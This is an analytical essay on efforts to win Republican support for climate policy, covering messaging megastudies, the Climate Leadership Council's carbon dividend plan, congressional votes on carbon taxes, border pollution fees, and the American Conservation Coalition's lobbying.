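*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 climate messages on 31,324 Americans. Each message took about five minutes and was compared with the same control group, which watched a video about tying knots. Participants could then sign a petition, write to their representative, donate money that the researchers supplied, or commit to actions such as marching or eating less beef.

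One message used elite cues from both parties. It described the 2021 Bipartisan Infrastructure Law, its spending on clean energy and public transport, and a White House ceremony with speeches by Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and the Republican senators Mitch McConnell and Rob Portman. Participants watched a video of Portman and one of Biden. They then read that this coalition and non-partisan experts wanted Americans to join in pressing for climate action.

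*A Megastudy of Behavioral Interventions*, Goldwert and Vlasceanu's supplement to the study, gives the results for each party. The table shows them converted to a scale from 0 to 100. For comparison, the last column shows the effect on Republicans of a different message, which described America's landscapes as pure and sacred and climate change as a stain on them.

| Type of action | Democrats, control | Republicans, control | Effect of elite cues on Democrats | Effect of elite cues on Republicans (95% range) | Effect of purity message on Republicans |
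|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising public awareness | 44 | 34 | +6 | −3 (−8 to +2) | +5 |
| Political | 57 | 41 | +3 | −2 (−6 to +2) | +4 |
| Financial | 50 | 35 | +2 | −2 (−6 to +3) | +7 |
| Lifestyle | 60 | 42 | 0 | −5 (−11 to 0) | +3 |

The elite cues raised Democrats' willingness to spread the word and to act politically. None of the four estimates for Republicans is positive. The fall in Republicans' lifestyle commitments is just statistically significant, but 17 messages and four outcomes make 68 comparisons among Republicans, and three or four would be significant by chance alone, so the fall is weak evidence that the message backfired. The evidence against a large benefit is stronger, since the ranges make a gain of more than two or three points among Republicans unlikely.

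A message meant to bring the parties together therefore seems to have pushed them further apart. On public awareness, the gap between Democrats and Republicans was 10 points in the control group and about 19 points among people who saw the elite cues. The difference between the two parties' responses is probably not due to chance.

This does not mean that Republican speakers are ineffective, because Goldwert and colleagues tested the message as a package and had no version with Portman alone or with the same words from someone else. Biden and Harris may have put off the Republicans whom McConnell and Portman were there to reassure. Portman's video was about speeding up permits for infrastructure, so he was not making much of a case for climate action. Several of the actions on offer were also tied to environmental activism, such as signing up for the newsletter of the campaign group 350.org,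 which a Republican could decline even after finding Portman convincing.

The result does count against the common campaign shortcut of adding a few Republican names to a coalition and expecting Republican voters to follow.

The purity message did better with Republicans, although it did not depend on a Republican speaker. Its seven-point effect on financial action was the largest effect of any of the 17 messages on Republicans, and its effects on political action and public awareness narrowly missed statistical significance. The largest of 17 effects is probably due partly to chance, so seven points is likely an overestimate. The result still suggests that campaigners should think as much about the message as about finding a conservative to deliver it.

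### Ten well-known messages

In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested the ten most-cited messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans. A journal accepts the plan for a registered report before the researchers collect the data, so it cannot reject the paper because the results disappoint. Six of the messages changed several attitudes, by one to four percentage points. The effects differed little between the parties, and no message increased donations to environmental groups.

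The study compared each message with a control group. It did not attribute the same text to different speakers. Online notes on the study, also titled *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, describe messages that differ in content: the scientific consensus, purity, and protecting the American way of life. The results are therefore evidence about whether campaigners should tailor messages to Republicans, but only indirect evidence about who should deliver them.

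The results are discouraging for tailoring messages to conservatives. According to the same notes, only 12 of 90 tests for a difference between the parties were significant, compared with the four or five expected by chance. The message that changed beliefs most was a plain statement that scientists agree, which nobody had designed for conservatives. If Republicans and Democrats respond alike to the same facts, only the choice of speaker could justify a special Republican message, and Carpenter and Cruz found that this choice helped little.

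In the two megastudies, Goldwert and colleagues found that most messages worked on Democrats but had little effect on Republicans, while Voelkel and colleagues found similar effects in both parties. This may be because the studies measured different things, since it is easier for a Republican to agree that the planet has warmed than to commit to a climate march. The donation results also differed. The purity message increased real donations in Goldwert's study, but no message did so in Voelkel's. Goldwert's participants had to write about whether America's natural treasures should stay pure, which may have engaged them more than a short text would.

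### Effects beside the partisan gap

According to the notes on Voelkel's study, the largest effect on belief was 3.1 points, about 14% of the gap between the parties. The messages moved both parties by similar amounts, so showing one to everybody would raise belief on both sides and leave the gap nearly unchanged. A campaign can narrow the gap only by reaching Republicans and not Democrats, or by using a message that works better on Republicans.

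Even if a campaign reached every Republican and nobody else, a three-point gain among Republicans would narrow the gap on Gallup's question only from 54 points to 51.

The gain may also be short-lived. Lyons and Hasell (2024) found only a brief effect in their experiment. Carpenter and Cruz took their final measurements straight after people read the message, so they did not test whether the effect lasted. Goldwert and colleagues invited participants back after two weeks and did not detect a lasting effect of any message on advocacy. Only about a quarter responded, or roughly 450 people per message, which by the formula above is enough to detect a difference of about 0.19 standard deviations. The most successful message initially had an effect of 0.30, so the follow-up would probably have detected the effect if it had fully persisted, but could easily have missed it if it had faded by half.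 The people who came back were also nine years younger on average than the original sample.

In *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* (Reinhart and Pobis, 2026), a Stanford University article, Voelkel compared one message to a session of physical therapy rather than surgery. A single message can show what would have to change, but the change needs repeating to last.

### From one exposure to a campaign

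A survey overstates the effect the same message would have in public. Survey participants have agreed to read it, while most people scroll past an advert. The postcards that Carnes and Henderson studied worked on attentive survey participants but not when sent by mail. Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to hear and answer accordingly. Finally, no one in the survey argues against the message, whereas a Republican who endorses a climate policy in public can expect conservative media to attack the policy and perhaps him.

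In other ways, a survey experiment understates the effect of a campaign. It usually shows people one message once, while the New Climate Voices adverts reached people about seven times in a month. A campaign can also target the voters it thinks are most persuadable, and its audience can pass the argument on to friends.

These biases can work in opposite directions. Suppose a message moves attentive viewers by three points and half of the remaining effect fades each week. If they see a fresh, equally effective message every week, the effect after the fourth is 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375, or about 5.6 points, nearly double what a one-off survey would find. But if only one in five people the campaign reaches pays attention, the average effect on everyone reached is 1.1 points, compared with three in the survey. Four weeks after the last message, that average falls to less than a tenth of a point.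 Real messages probably become less effective with repetition, which would lower these figures further.

Voelkel's team plans field experiments with the most effective messages, according to Reinhart and Pobis. Those would deal with the problem of attention, but a test of messengers also needs speakers whom the audience already knows. Carpenter and Cruz's participants read only a few lines of background about a radio host before he asked them to accept a tax on meat. A real host has spent years earning his listeners' trust and might persuade some of them where a stranger could not. He could also lose listeners who saw his support for the tax as a betrayal.

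## The Climate Leadership Council and its carbon dividend plan

James Baker and George Shultz had been familiar to Republicans in Washington for decades, unlike the radio host in the meat tax experiment. Each had served as both secretary of state and treasury secretary under Republican presidents. In February 2017 they joined Henry Paulson, George W. Bush's treasury secretary, and five other authors in proposing a carbon dividend plan, under which the government would tax carbon emissions and pay the revenue back to residents in equal shares. Ted Halstead, one of the authors, founded the Climate Leadership Council to promote the plan.

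republicEn also wants a carbon tax, but it tries to persuade conservative voters and hopes they will press Congress. The Council started with the politicians. It hoped that if enough famous Republicans, large companies and economists endorsed the idea, Republicans in office would feel safe doing the same.

### A tax, a payment, a border charge and fewer rules

The Climate Leadership Council's *Bipartisan Climate Roadmap* (2020) describes the plan in the most detail. The carbon tax would start at $40 per ton of carbon dioxide, in 2017 dollars. Companies would pay it where fuel enters the economy, at the mine, well, port or refinery, and would pass much of the cost on to customers. Burning a gallon of gasoline releases about nine kilograms of carbon dioxide, so a gallon would cost about 36 cents more.

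The 2017 version said only that the price would rise over time. Citizens' Climate Lobby, a grassroots group that campaigns for a similar tax, says in its guide *The Climate Leadership Council's Carbon Dividends Plan* that the Council later set the increase at 5% a year above inflation. A tax that began in 2021 would reach $79 by 2035, when the Council expected emissions to be half their 2005 level. If emissions ran above the path to that target, the yearly increase would rise to 7.5%, and then to 10% if there was no improvement after two more years.

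The government would send an equal payment every quarter to each resident with a Social Security number. The first payment would go out a quarter before the tax took effect, so people would receive money before they paid higher prices.

The border carbon adjustment would work much like the one in Bob Inglis's 2009 bill, but would exempt trade with countries that had a comparable carbon price.

In exchange for the tax, environmentalists would give up regulations. The 2020 plan would have ended federal limits on carbon dioxide from power plants and factories and barred new limits, though the old ones would have returned if Congress later weakened the tax. The plan would have left in place the endangerment finding, a 2009 ruling that greenhouse gases endanger health and welfare. That ruling was the basis of federal climate rules. An early version of the plan also protected companies from lawsuits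 over their past emissions, but the Council removed that protection in September 2019.

The trade made sense for Republicans only if they could not get rid of the rules without accepting a carbon tax. When the Council published its plan, Donald Trump had just become president and had promised to scrap the Obama administration's limits on power plants. In 2026 his administration repealed the endangerment finding itself, so Republicans who wanted less climate regulation got it without voting for a tax.

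### How $40 a ton becomes $2,000 a family

The payment to each person is

price per ton × tons taxed × share of revenue paid out ÷ number of people

The United States emitted about 5.3 billion tons of carbon dioxide in 2017. At $40 a ton, a tax on all of it would raise $212 billion. Scientific American's *Republicans Offer to Tax Carbon Emissions* reported a figure of about $194 billion. If the government shared $212 billion equally among 325 million people, each would get $652, and a family of four would get about $2,600.

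The Council promised only about $2,000, probably because the government could not pay out everything the carbon tax raised. Companies that pay the tax have less money left for profits and wages, so the Treasury collects less in income and payroll taxes. Official budget estimates usually assume that this loss equals about a quarter of what such a new tax raises. Holding back a quarter leaves $159 billion, or $489 per person and $1,957 for a family of four. Citizens' Climate Lobby points out that the Council did not say whether the government would hold back this money or tax the dividends instead.

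At $40 a ton, a family that receives $2,000 would break even if its fuel and other purchases accounted for 50 tons of carbon dioxide a year. A family responsible for 40 tons would pay $1,600 in higher prices and gain $400, while one responsible for 70 tons would pay $2,800 and lose $800. Richer families usually buy more, so they tend to cause more emissions. The Council estimated that about 70% of families would gain.

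The Council also promised that the payment would grow as emissions fell. This would happen only while the tax rate rose faster than emissions fell. Under the Council's targets, a tax of $79 a ton on about 3 billion tons would raise about $240 billion in 2035, in 2017 dollars. That is 13% more than at the start, but population growth would absorb more than half of the increase. If emissions later fell by more than about 5% a year, the payments would shrink. The Council expected the payments to be popular enough to protect the tax from repeal, but if the tax cut emissions enough, they would eventually become too small to do so.

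### Former secretaries and large companies

Martin Feldstein, who had chaired Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers, listed his co-authors and their government posts in *A Conservative Plan to Combat Global Warming* (Feldstein, 2017). He said he did this "to emphasize the level of conservative support". The list was meant as an elite cue, aimed at politicians as much as at voters.

The authors had little to lose by sending it, however. None of them had held public office since 2009, so no primary challenger could punish them, and their endorsement was not the costly signal that a sitting senator's would have been. They also came from a part of the party that Trump had just defeated. Paulson had announced in 2016 that he would vote for Hillary Clinton. In the White House, Trump's economic adviser Gary Cohn gave the plan a hearing and reportedly earned the nickname "Carbon Tax Cohn", according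 to Inside Climate News' *House Votes to Denounce Carbon Taxes. Where Was the Climate Solutions Caucus?*

The Council soon added supporters from outside the party, including the Democratic economists Lawrence Summers and Janet Yellen and the former United Nations climate chief Christiana Figueres. By 2020 it was calling itself the broadest climate coalition in American history. Broad support helps show that a plan is reasonable, but it weakens the message that the plan is conservative. Goldwert and colleagues later found no sign that a message about a bipartisan coalition made Republican voters more willing to act, and there is little reason to think Yellen's support would reassure Republican politicians.

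In January 2019 the Wall Street Journal published the *Economists' Statement on Carbon Dividends*, which more than 3,500 American economists eventually signed, including 27 Nobel laureates and four former chairs of the Federal Reserve. The statement called a carbon tax the most cost-effective way to cut emissions at the necessary speed. It recommended raising the tax steadily, adding a border adjustment, and replacing less efficient regulations. Economists have authority on these points. The statement also recommended equal rebates to maximize the tax's "fairness and political viability". Economic theory cannot settle whether rebates make a tax politically viable, because that depends on how voters and legislators behave. The statement called the measure a carbon tax throughout, but the Council preferred "fee", and Baker said he did not consider it a tax because people would get all the money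 back. Few Republican opponents accepted the distinction.

The Council left lobbying to a sister organization, Americans for Carbon Dividends, chaired by Trent Lott, a former Republican Senate leader, and John Breaux, a former Democratic senator. Inside Climate News named the lobbying group's early funders as the nuclear power company Exelon, the solar manufacturer First Solar and the wind industry's trade association. A carbon tax would make nuclear, solar and wind power more competitive. The Council itself refused donations from the industries the plan would affect most, so that it could act as an honest broker between them, but the lobbying group relied on corporate money and raised over $5 million in 2019. The Council's 26 corporate members had combined annual revenue of $2.8 trillion. Even if they had given all of that $5 million, it would have come to about $2 per million dollars of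 revenue.

### ExxonMobil and the value of an endorsement

ExxonMobil was one of five large oil companies among the Council's founding members. In June 2021, Britain's Channel 4 News broadcast a video call with a senior ExxonMobil lobbyist, who thought he was talking to a recruiter. Unearthed, Greenpeace UK's investigative unit, had secretly recorded the call. The lobbyist said he did not expect a carbon tax to become law and supporting one gave ExxonMobil a talking point. The company's chief executive said the remarks did not represent its position. The Council suspended ExxonMobil that August.

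One lobbyist's remarks do not prove that the other companies were insincere, and some, like Exelon, stood to profit from the tax. But a company risks little by endorsing a bill it expects to fail. If the bill did pass, an oil company would get relief from regulation in return, and until September 2019 the plan also offered protection from climate lawsuits. A Republican legislator who wanted to know whether businesses would defend him after he voted for a carbon tax could learn more from how much they spent on the campaign than from their endorsements.

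### Three votes on a carbon tax

The House has voted three times since 2016 on a resolution that condemns a carbon tax as harmful to the American economy. The resolutions have no legal force, but the votes put each member's position on record. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank that opposes carbon taxes, reported the party totals for the earlier votes in *House Passes Resolutions Opposing Carbon Tax and Obama’s Oil Tax* and *House Votes for Scalise Resolution Opposing Carbon Taxes*. The 2024 totals come from ProPublica's *House Vote 97*.

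| Vote | Result | Republicans for | Republicans against | Democrats for | Democrats against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | 237–163 | 231 | 0 | 6 | 163 |
| July 2018 | 229–180 | 222 | 6 | 7 | 174 |
| March 2024 | 222–196 | 212 | 1 | 10 | 195 |

Carlos Curbelo, a Florida Republican who was about to introduce his own carbon tax, called the 2018 result a small victory. "We went from zero to seven," he said in Axios' *House votes to condemn a carbon tax* (2018), counting the six Republicans who voted no and one who voted "present". By that measure the starting point was one, because David Jolly of Florida had voted "present" in 2016. The increase from zero no votes to six was still a real change, though it is hard to credit the lobbying group, which had formed only a few weeks earlier.

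Curbelo also predicted that more Republicans would have voted no if they'd had time to study his bill. Over the next six years they had his bill, the economists' statement and the Council's detailed plan to study, but in 2024 the only Republican who voted no was Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, who had also done so in 2018. The other five dissenters from 2018, Curbelo, Ileana Ros-Lehtinen, Mia Love, Trey Hollingsworth and Francis Rooney, had all left the House by then. The number fell from six to one because they had left and no other Republican voted no in their place, not because five Republicans changed their minds.

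Private sympathy for the plan was probably wider than these votes suggest. The resolutions condemned a carbon tax in general, and Curbelo himself agreed that a carbon tax "on its own" could harm the economy, so a member could vote yes and still like a version that paid the money back. Steve Valk of Citizens' Climate Lobby told Inside Climate News that a no vote would also count against a Republican when party leaders handed out committee seats. Members who voted no took that risk without changing any law. But the Council had recruited its former secretaries to make such a risk easier to bear, and the votes suggest that this did not work.

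The tax also lost support among Democrats in the 2024 vote. Ten voted to condemn it, up from six in 2016, and most of the ten were at risk of losing their seats that November, according to *Dems join Republicans to pass anti-carbon tax measure* (Dumain, 2024). Americans for Tax Reform, which campaigned for the resolution, took the result as proof that it had momentum.

### The few Republican sponsors

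No member of Congress appears to have introduced the Council's own plan as a bill. The nearest equivalent was the Energy Innovation and Carbon Dividend Act, which Citizens' Climate Lobby supported. It would have charged a carbon fee starting at $15 a ton and rising by $10 a year, and paid the revenue to households every month. Four of the nearly 290 Republicans in Congress sponsored it in 2018: Fitzpatrick, Rooney and Dave Trott in the House, and Jeff Flake in the Senate. Trott and Flake were about to leave Congress. Only Rooney sponsored the 2019 version, and he announced his retirement later that year.

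By the 2025–26 session, Fitzpatrick was the only Republican left sponsoring a broad carbon price. *Carbon Pricing Proposals in the 119th Congress* (Windorf and Ye, 2026) describes five such bills, and Democrats or their allies wrote the other four. Fitzpatrick's bill, which he introduced with the Democrat Salud Carbajal, has much in common with the Council's plan. Its carbon price would start at $40 a ton and rise by 5% a year above inflation. The bill would also create a border carbon adjustment and suspend many greenhouse gas regulations.

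But it has no general dividend. Three-quarters of the revenue would go into a fund mainly for infrastructure, with some money for poorer households, displaced energy workers and research. This is partly because the bill would also abolish federal fuel taxes, which help pay for highways. Even so, the only Republican in Congress who was still sponsoring a carbon tax had left out the dividend, which the Council expected to make the tax popular.

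### Whether payments win support

The Council had good reason to expect the payments to make a carbon tax more popular. *How a Capitalist Should Tackle Climate Change* (Halstead, 2017), by the Council's founder, argues that carbon taxes are unpopular mainly because people pay now for benefits that go to others later. Returning the revenue would give voters a benefit they could see at once.

Morning Consult polled 1,991 registered voters for the Council in early 2020, and 65% supported charging fossil fuel companies for their emissions and giving the money back to Americans. Supporters outnumbered opponents by four to one overall and two to one among Republicans. An earlier poll for the Council by the Republican strategist Frank Luntz found 75% support among Republicans under 40.

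Ratios like these make support look firmer than it is. If 65% are in favor and supporters outnumber opponents four to one, about 16% are opposed and 19% have no opinion. The summary of the question also mentions that fossil fuel companies would pay, but not that gasoline prices would rise, which an opponent would bring up first. In the same poll, 56% of voters said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported the plan. That is easy to say in a survey about carbon dividends, but few Republicans give global warming much weight when they vote.

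In *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing*, Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues (2022) studied Canada and Switzerland, where governments paid such rebates. They surveyed a panel of Canadians five times before, during and after the introduction of a national carbon tax and rebate in 2019, and also surveyed a large sample of Swiss residents. In both countries, many people did not know they were receiving a rebate, and people substantially underestimated its size.

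One possible explanation is that the payments were hard to see. Switzerland pays its rebate as a discount on health insurance, and Canada at first paid it through the annual tax return. The quarterly checks the Council proposed would be harder to miss. But when the researchers told some participants the true amount of their own rebate, support for the tax rose only modestly in Switzerland, and in Canada the information may even have widened the divide between supporters of different parties. Poor visibility therefore cannot be the whole problem. People who already distrust a carbon tax may see a rebate as a small part of what the tax has cost them, whatever its actual size.

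Canada later provided a harder test of the Council's argument that dividends would make a carbon tax last. It switched to quarterly payments in 2022, and the government said that most households received more than they paid. The Conservatives still made repealing the tax a central promise. The Liberals had introduced the tax, but in 2025 their new prime minister, Mark Carney, ended the consumer charge and the rebates shortly before an election. The payments did not save the tax, but inflation and the government's unpopularity had much to do with its repeal, so Canada does not prove that dividends always fail.

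This doesn't directly contradict the Council's polls, because people can like the idea of a tax on companies that pays them money and later dislike the tax when fuel prices rise. A Republican legislator deciding whether to risk his seat needs to know how voters will feel after the tax begins, so the Canadian evidence is more useful to him than a poll about a proposal.

### From a carbon tax to tariffs

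The Council still describes the carbon dividend as its founding idea, but most of its work is now on other things. In 2022 it opened a Center for Climate and Trade, according to its *Our History*. The menu on its website used to list carbon dividends among its solutions, but now lists electricity infrastructure, border adjustments, critical minerals, data, and investment and exports. The Council listed 20 publications between late May and early September 2026, and none of their opening summaries mentions a carbon tax or a dividend.

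The audience and the argument have changed too. The Climate Leadership Council's *Building the Coalition of a Plurilateral Trade Agreement* (2026) advises the Trump administration on which countries to include in an agreement on minerals for energy technology. It argues that the Chinese Communist Party exploits its control of supply chains. Like the new opening of Inglis's talks, this argument can win Republicans over without changing what they think about emissions.

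The Foreign Pollution Fee Act, which Republican senators Bill Cassidy and Lindsey Graham reintroduced in April 2025, is the proposal closest to the Council's original plan. It would charge a fee on high-emission imports of goods such as steel, aluminum, cement, glass and fertilizer (Axios, *Cassidy hopes Trump tariffs include room for carbon*, 2025). In a *Statement on Senator Cassidy's Foreign Pollution Fee Act of 2025*, the Council's chief executive called the bill a significant step forward.

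The bill takes the border charge from the Council's plan but leaves out the domestic carbon tax it was meant to match. An earlier draft imposed no fee on American manufacturers and no carbon price on American production, according to Bloomberg Government (2024). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trade Tools for Climate Action* says that most such American proposals are not true border adjustments, because there is no domestic carbon price for them to match.

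Suppose, for example, that an American mill releases one ton of carbon dioxide for each ton of steel and a foreign mill releases two. Under the Council's plan, at $40 per ton of carbon dioxide, the American mill would pay $40 and the foreign mill $80 on each ton of steel sold in the United States, so both would save money by cutting emissions. If the same fee applied only to imports, and only to their emissions above the American level, the foreign mill would pay $40 and the American mill nothing. The foreign mill would still have a reason to cut emissions, at least for the steel it sells to Americans, but the American mill would have no new reason to.

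American emissions might even rise. Trellis' *How to propose climate legislation in today's political climate* (2025) notes that domestic manufacturers could increase production to replace the lost imports. Global emissions could still fall if those manufacturers were cleaner than the foreign ones they replaced. The size of that benefit depends on how many goods the fee covers, and the sponsors have been narrowing the fee. According to American Action Forum's *The New U.S. Carbon Tariff Proposal*, the 2025 bill dropped the 2024 draft's 15% charge on all covered imports. The fee would now apply only to goods with higher emissions than their American equivalents, and would no longer cover oil and gas.

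Republican senators wrote the bill, which would make importers pay for greenhouse gas emissions, and supporters can fairly say that the carbon dividend never achieved this. Roll Call's *As European tax looms, a border fee draws bipartisan focus* (2023) reported that the Republican Kevin Cramer and the Democrats Sheldon Whitehouse and Chris Coons also broadly supported import fees, although the two parties tended to have different reasons. Such a fee needs reliable figures on the emissions from making each product. According to Tsai's *Where U.S. carbon policy is being decided in 2026* (2026), Congress has directed an Energy Department laboratory to study this, with results due in January 2027. A future Congress could use the same figures for a domestic tax.

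Opponents take that possibility seriously. Americans for Tax Reform fought an earlier bill to collect emissions data because it thought the data would prepare the way for a domestic carbon tax. But the import fee appeals to Republicans largely because foreigners appear to pay it. Adding a charge on American factories would remove that appeal, and the 2024 vote suggests that few Republicans would accept one. Unless that changes, the fee is better understood as a trade policy with some climate benefit than as a first step towards the Council's plan. It is mostly a retreat from the Council's original aim of halving American emissions by 2035 through a tax on all of them.

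Graham's career followed a similar path. In 2009 he was negotiating a broad climate bill with the Democrat John Kerry and the independent Joe Lieberman, as Cama (2026) recalls in *Part of Lindsey Graham’s legacy*. By 2025 he was sponsoring a fee on imports.

Even this narrower bill has now lost both of its main sponsors. *Cassidy plans to keep pushing foreign pollution bill* (Davidson, 2026) reports that Cassidy came third in his Republican primary in May 2026 after falling out with Trump and his supporters. His defeat is therefore weak evidence about whether the bill lost him votes. He said he would use his remaining months in the Senate to push for the bill because he believed Trump would support it. Graham died that July. Siegel (2026), in *Q&A*, quotes Cassidy as saying that, if nothing else, he had "moved the Overton window", the range of ideas that politicians can safely discuss. He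 may be right about an import fee, but the Council had hoped to make it safe for Republicans to support a carbon tax on Americans.

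## The American Conservation Coalition's work inside the Republican Party

The American Conservation Coalition mainly asks Republicans for policies they already support, such as nuclear power and faster permitting. republicEn and the Climate Leadership Council built their campaigns around a carbon tax, which almost every Republican in Congress rejected. The coalition's founders were conservative students who stayed loyal to the party and soon dropped their support for the tax, hoping that Republicans who had ignored critics would listen to allies.

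The coalition has since gained regular access to cabinet secretaries, and in December 2026 President Trump signed a law that met one of its main demands. It is much less clear whether the coalition changed what Republicans do or learned to ask for what Republicans already wanted.

### Giving up the carbon price

Benji Backer founded the coalition with fellow students in 2017, during his first year of college. He told Resources, the magazine of the think tank Resources for the Future, that he had cared about climate change since grade school and, at age ten, had asked his parents to let him volunteer for John McCain's presidential campaign. Danielle Franz, then Danielle Butcher, helped him launch the group and is now its chief executive.

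At first the coalition resembled the rest of the eco-right. InfluenceWatch, a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center, found an archived page from September 2017 on which the coalition called for "a carbon pricing policy" that would also cut costly regulations. Bob Inglis endorsed the new group, as did a co-founder of the Sunrise Movement, the left-wing campaign behind the Green New Deal.

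The coalition later deleted the line about carbon pricing. In August 2018 it published "Let's Stay Away from the Carbon Tax Debate", an article criticizing Carlos Curbelo's bill, and in 2019 it called Brian Fitzpatrick's carbon tax "doomed legislation", though it had endorsed both men for re-election in 2018. Franz wrote in 2019 that a political consensus for carbon pricing had not emerged "and it likely never will", and none has emerged since.

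According to a Grist profile, the coalition's main aims by January 2025 were to expand nuclear power, speed up permits and outcompete China in every kind of energy, including oil and gas. *Green group looks to use its clout with Republicans* (Cama, 2025) reported that the coalition still accepts that humans are changing the climate. The coalition supported the parts of the Democrats' 2022 climate law that helped nuclear power and critical minerals, but not the law as a whole.

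### Members and access

The coalition had about 5,000 members in 2021, when it hired Stephen Perkins to recruit more. It had roughly 60,000 at the end of 2024 and 100,000 a year later, according to its own *ACC Reaches 100,000 Grassroots Members in 2025* (2026). *How a Republican Conservation Group Became a Data Center Booster* (Green, 2026), an investigation for the climate news site DeSmog, put the figure at about 150,000 in November 2026. Perkins told Grist that most members were right-of-center students and young professionals.

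The coalition did not explain in its announcement what makes someone a member. Some members lobby Congress, while others may only have filled in a form. The coalition held nearly 500 events in 2025 and gained about 40,000 members. Events would have had to recruit an average of about 80 people each to account for all of them, so many probably signed up in other ways, such as through adverts.

The figures also don't show that the coalition changed anyone's mind. Young Republicans were already more likely than older ones to accept that humans cause warming, so the coalition may mostly have brought together people who agreed with it. That could still be useful, because politicians notice an organized minority more easily than a scattered one. Many members also go on to work in government. Perkins said the coalition's staff can hardly enter a congressional office without meeting someone who knew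 the group from college.

Those meetings were harder to get at first. Perkins recalled that it was then "tough" even to say "climate" among conservatives. In 2019 Andrew Wheeler, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), signed an agreement with the coalition to involve young environmental leaders in the agency's programs. The next year, John Curtis, then a Utah congressman, got the idea for the House's Conservative Climate Caucus on a hike with the coalition.

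In August 2023 a student member asked the Republican presidential candidates during their televised debate how they would calm fears that the party didn't care about climate change. The candidates deflected, but some young conservatives thought it was progress that the subject had come up at all. The coalition also invited candidates to town halls on climate, but only Vivek Ramaswamy and Doug Burgum accepted, according to Cama. In July 2024 the coalition sponsored the Republican National Convention and had a booth there for the first time.

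When Trump won that November, the coalition's leaders congratulated him and looked forward to "an America-first climate strategy". They already knew three of his choices for senior posts. Burgum became interior secretary. Chris Wright, the new energy secretary, had spoken at the coalition's 2023 summit and hosted a fundraiser for it. The coalition had endorsed Lee Zeldin, the new head of the EPA, when he was in Congress. It still had access to senior officials in 2026. The American Conservation Coalition's *ACC Co-Hosts 2026 Energy Imperatives Summit* (2026) describes a conference that June where the deputy energy secretary and the chair of the White House Council on Environmental Quality spoke.

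But officials can like a group without following its advice. Within 13 months of Trump's inauguration, Burgum's Interior Department had opened 13.1 million acres of federal land to coal leasing, Wright's Energy Department had published a report questioning how much harm greenhouse gases do, and Zeldin's EPA had repealed the endangerment finding.

### Backer and "Make America Beautiful Again"

Backer stopped running the coalition day to day in 2023 but stayed on its board. In January 2025 he launched Nature Is Nonpartisan, which works with both parties on land, water and wildlife. He was leading that group when he helped with Trump's "Make America Beautiful Again" order of July 2025, so the order is only partly the coalition's achievement.

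The order set up a commission to propose policies on conservation, wildlife, clean water and access to public land. The New York Sun's *A Young Conservative's Case for Environmental Activism* reports that Backer pitched the idea to Burgum and Zeldin by telling them that neglecting outdoor recreation would hurt the economy, that dirty air and water made Americans ill, and that wildfires cost the country tens of billions of dollars a year. None of these arguments required them to accept any claim about climate change.

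A few months later, Backer told Resources that there had "not been a lot of progress on that yet, admittedly". He said most Americans do not count the environment among their top five issues, so politicians expect no political consequences for ignoring it. Polls have shown the same low priority among Republicans for years. Meanwhile, the administration was shrinking national monuments and reopening land to fossil fuel leasing, according to The Daily Climate's *Conservatives confront Trump land trades and climate rollbacks*, a digest of a Grist report. The digest quotes Christine Todd Whitman, who ran the EPA under George W. Bush and had endorsed the coalition at its launch. "You've got to watch what they're doing," she said, "not just what they're saying."

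Backer had more success opposing a sale of public land. In 2025 the Republican senator Mike Lee proposed selling about three million acres of federal land as part of Trump's budget bill. Backer posted photographs of himself in places the government could have sold under the plan, and the post spread widely. Soon the podcaster Joe Rogan, the outdoor companies Patagonia and REI, and politicians in both parties were objecting too. Lee dropped the plan, officially because of a technicality in the Senate's rules, but Backer says the real reason was that too many senators, including Republicans, opposed it. Backer then helped four Republican and four Democratic senators form a conservation caucus.

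If Backer is right, the episode shows that conservatives can defeat a Republican proposal when it threatens something many Republican voters use. He may have been among the first to object, but he also says that better-known critics soon drew more attention than he did, so Lee might have backed down without him. The sale would also have taken away forests where people hunt and hike, a loss much easier to picture than a change in emissions.

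### The campaign for the tax credits

Defending the 2022 law's clean-energy tax credits was harder for the coalition, because this time party leaders opposed its goal. Trump has called renewable energy a "scam". The Daily Climate reports that the coalition and Nature Is Nonpartisan together ran a $2.65 million push to preserve the credits, and that Congress mostly undid what the push achieved.

Other groups also campaigned to keep the credits. Built for America, a business-backed group with Republican ties, spent $1.5 million on adverts in conservative media urging six Republican senators to keep them, according to Axios' *Trump-y IRA ad push targets six GOP senators* (2025). The American Clean Power Association, a trade group, spent $3.8 million on lobbying in a single quarter, according to The Daily Climate's *Renewable energy lobbyists spend millions to fight GOP rollback of climate incentives*.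 Together, these campaigns cost about $8 million, and hundreds of billions of dollars in incentives were at stake. Congress still repealed or scaled back most of the credits, but some provisions survived, which advocates called a victory. The coalition may have helped to save them, but nobody can tell how much because so many groups were lobbying for the same thing.

After the defeat, the coalition's political arm, ACC Action (2026), published a list in January 2026 of "policy champions" among senators, representatives and governors. It chose them for their work on subjects such as nuclear power, faster permits, the revival of American industry, farming, forests and public land. It named neither climate change nor the tax credits, so a legislator who had voted six months earlier to cut the credits could apparently still qualify. Not punishing such votes lets the coalition keep its allies,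 but it also gives them little reason to worry about opposing it again.

### The Energy Department's climate report

In July 2025 Wright's department published its report on greenhouse gases and invited comments. The American Conservation Coalition (2025) replied in September. It praised the department for encouraging "open and honest dialogue" and agreed that public discussion had overstated the worst-case scenarios. But it added that "rejecting alarmism doesn't mean we should cast doubt on the problem altogether." It listed more frequent heatwaves, longer droughts, worse wildfires and rising seas, and concluded that "reducing emissions is needed".

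The coalition publicly disagreed with an official whom its president, Chris Barnard, had called a personal friend, but so gently that the department could easily have read its comment as support with a reservation. The coalition identified no error in the report and did not ask the department to correct or withdraw it. Instead, it suggested a new National Climate Assessment, the government's main review of climate impacts, that would include "all scientific viewpoints". Much of the rest of the comment was about nuclear power, permits and the danger of leaving energy markets to China.

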